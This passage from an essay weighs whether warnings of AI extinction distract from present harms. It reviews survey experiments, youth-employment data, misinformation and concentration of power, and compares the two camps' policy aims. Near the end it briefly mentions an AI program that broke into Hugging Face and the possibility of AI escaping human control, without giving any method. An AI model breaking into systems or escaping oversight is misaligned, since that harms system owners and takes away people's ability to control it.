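None of this shows that talk of catastrophe distracts anybody. Researchers can investigate whether attention to one problem reduces attention to the other, whereas which problem matters more depends on probabilities and moral views. Someone could believe that extinction matters far more than bias and still admit that discussing extinction draws attention away from bias.

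Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect of such warnings on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. Some read five news headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

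The frightening headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a statistically doubtful 0.12 in the third. They should have fallen if people had a limited amount of worry to divide between the two. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

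One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third experiment was larger and showed no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so one would expect an odd result or two.

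*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, says the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is about as much as the experiments can support.

### Funders and legislators

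A survey participant can rate both dangers higher, but a foundation can't spend the same $10 million twice, and a legislative committee that devotes its last hearing of the year to rogue AI can't use it to discuss wage theft. Legislators also depend on the witnesses they hear. If they invite experts on catastrophe, they may never hear from a man who was wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, even if their voters are worried about the technology.

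*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. To find out, somebody would have to trace grants and legislative time from before 2023 to the present, looking at amounts as well as shares. For example, a foundation might have spent $10 million on AI, all of it on present harms, and now spend $30 million, with $12 million going to present harms. The share would have fallen to 40%, but the victims would be better off because spending on present harms would have risen by $2 million.

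The evidence so far is indirect. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee responsible still would not rule out catastrophe. At least some legislators were therefore guarding against distraction, though people usually give such warnings only when they think distraction is a real risk.

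Warnings of extinction may also draw less attention away from present harms than either side supposes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations with a professional interest in campaigning, and they were writing ten months before Coxon's post, though its 150 million views do not amount to sustained mobilisation.

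### Jobs

Mohler complains that AI, like other labour-saving machines, will enrich its owners while workers lose their jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best American evidence on the jobs, using records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

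There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and no widespread displacement across the economy. Firms seem mostly to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible. However, the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to say how much of the gap AI caused.

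The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that use AI heavily employ about as many people as one would expect from other firms' records.

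In November 2026, MoneySense reported on a Statistics Canada study that found little evidence that AI had caused a decline in youth hiring. Earlier Canadian figures also suggest caution about blaming AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reported that businesses had been hiring less since chatbots arrived, whether or not the jobs were exposed to AI, so looking only at exposed jobs would have made chatbots seem responsible.

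Harm to young jobseekers is harder to see than a wrongful arrest. A graduate who doesn't get an interview can't tell whether the reason was AI, interest rates or a better candidate, so nobody can name the victims. The studies also don't test Mohler's main point, because they measure jobs and not profits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little change in base pay so far, but showing whether the owners are keeping the gains would require comparing profits with wages.

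### Misinformation and concentrated power

There is less evidence about misinformation. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments put it among the most pressing risks of AI, along with bias and job losses, but this shows only that they were worried about it, not how much damage it has done. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* mentions misinformation wars in Kenya that predate large language models, and predicts that the consequences of AI will be much more significant in the global South. The Kenyan example shows that misinformation does serious harm, but also that propagandists could spread it without chatbots. Anyone who blames AI therefore needs to show that it has made the lies cheaper to produce, more numerous or more convincing.

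Concentration of power is easier to see, at least where it involves money. Few people could afford to fund a super PAC like Leading the Future, though its defeats in November 2026 suggest that spending on this scale does not reliably win elections. Voters have much less say over who can use the most capable models, or what those models will refuse to do. People in both traditions have nearly the same worry here, since a company that kept perfect control of a superintelligence would have more power than any government.

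### Where the two sides agree, and where they don't

The two groups have agreed on much from the start. The pause letter's signatories wanted independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks on synthetic media and new regulators, while the Stochastic Parrots authors wanted transparency and accountability. Both also denied that the race to build larger systems was inevitable.

Safety campaigners have since moved closer to their critics' language. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns against replacing people in ever more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". Three days later, former presidents and prime ministers joined Nobel laureates and AI leaders in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), which covers both present harms and the rapid growth of AI's capabilities. Declarations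 are easy to make, so how these organisations spend their money would be better evidence of their priorities.

The agreement weakens when people have to write the rules. Outside testers with a limited budget must decide whether to look for racial bias or for the ability to break into a power grid. Legal liability works quite well for present harms, because a victim can sue and a company can pay. It is a poor deterrent to extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, so people who fear catastrophe tend to want developers to need government approval before they build dangerous systems.

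Even if one side's problem were completely solved, the other's could remain. A company could pay its workers well, license all its training data and still build an AI it can't control. It could also build one it controls perfectly and use it to put millions of people out of work.

Bender's disagreement is more basic. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or about to exist. If she is right, it makes little sense to ask when "AI" will escape human control, and regulators should ask what a particular company's product does to particular people. But a safety researcher could stop using the term and still want to know whether the program that broke into Hugging Face will be able to do something worse next year.
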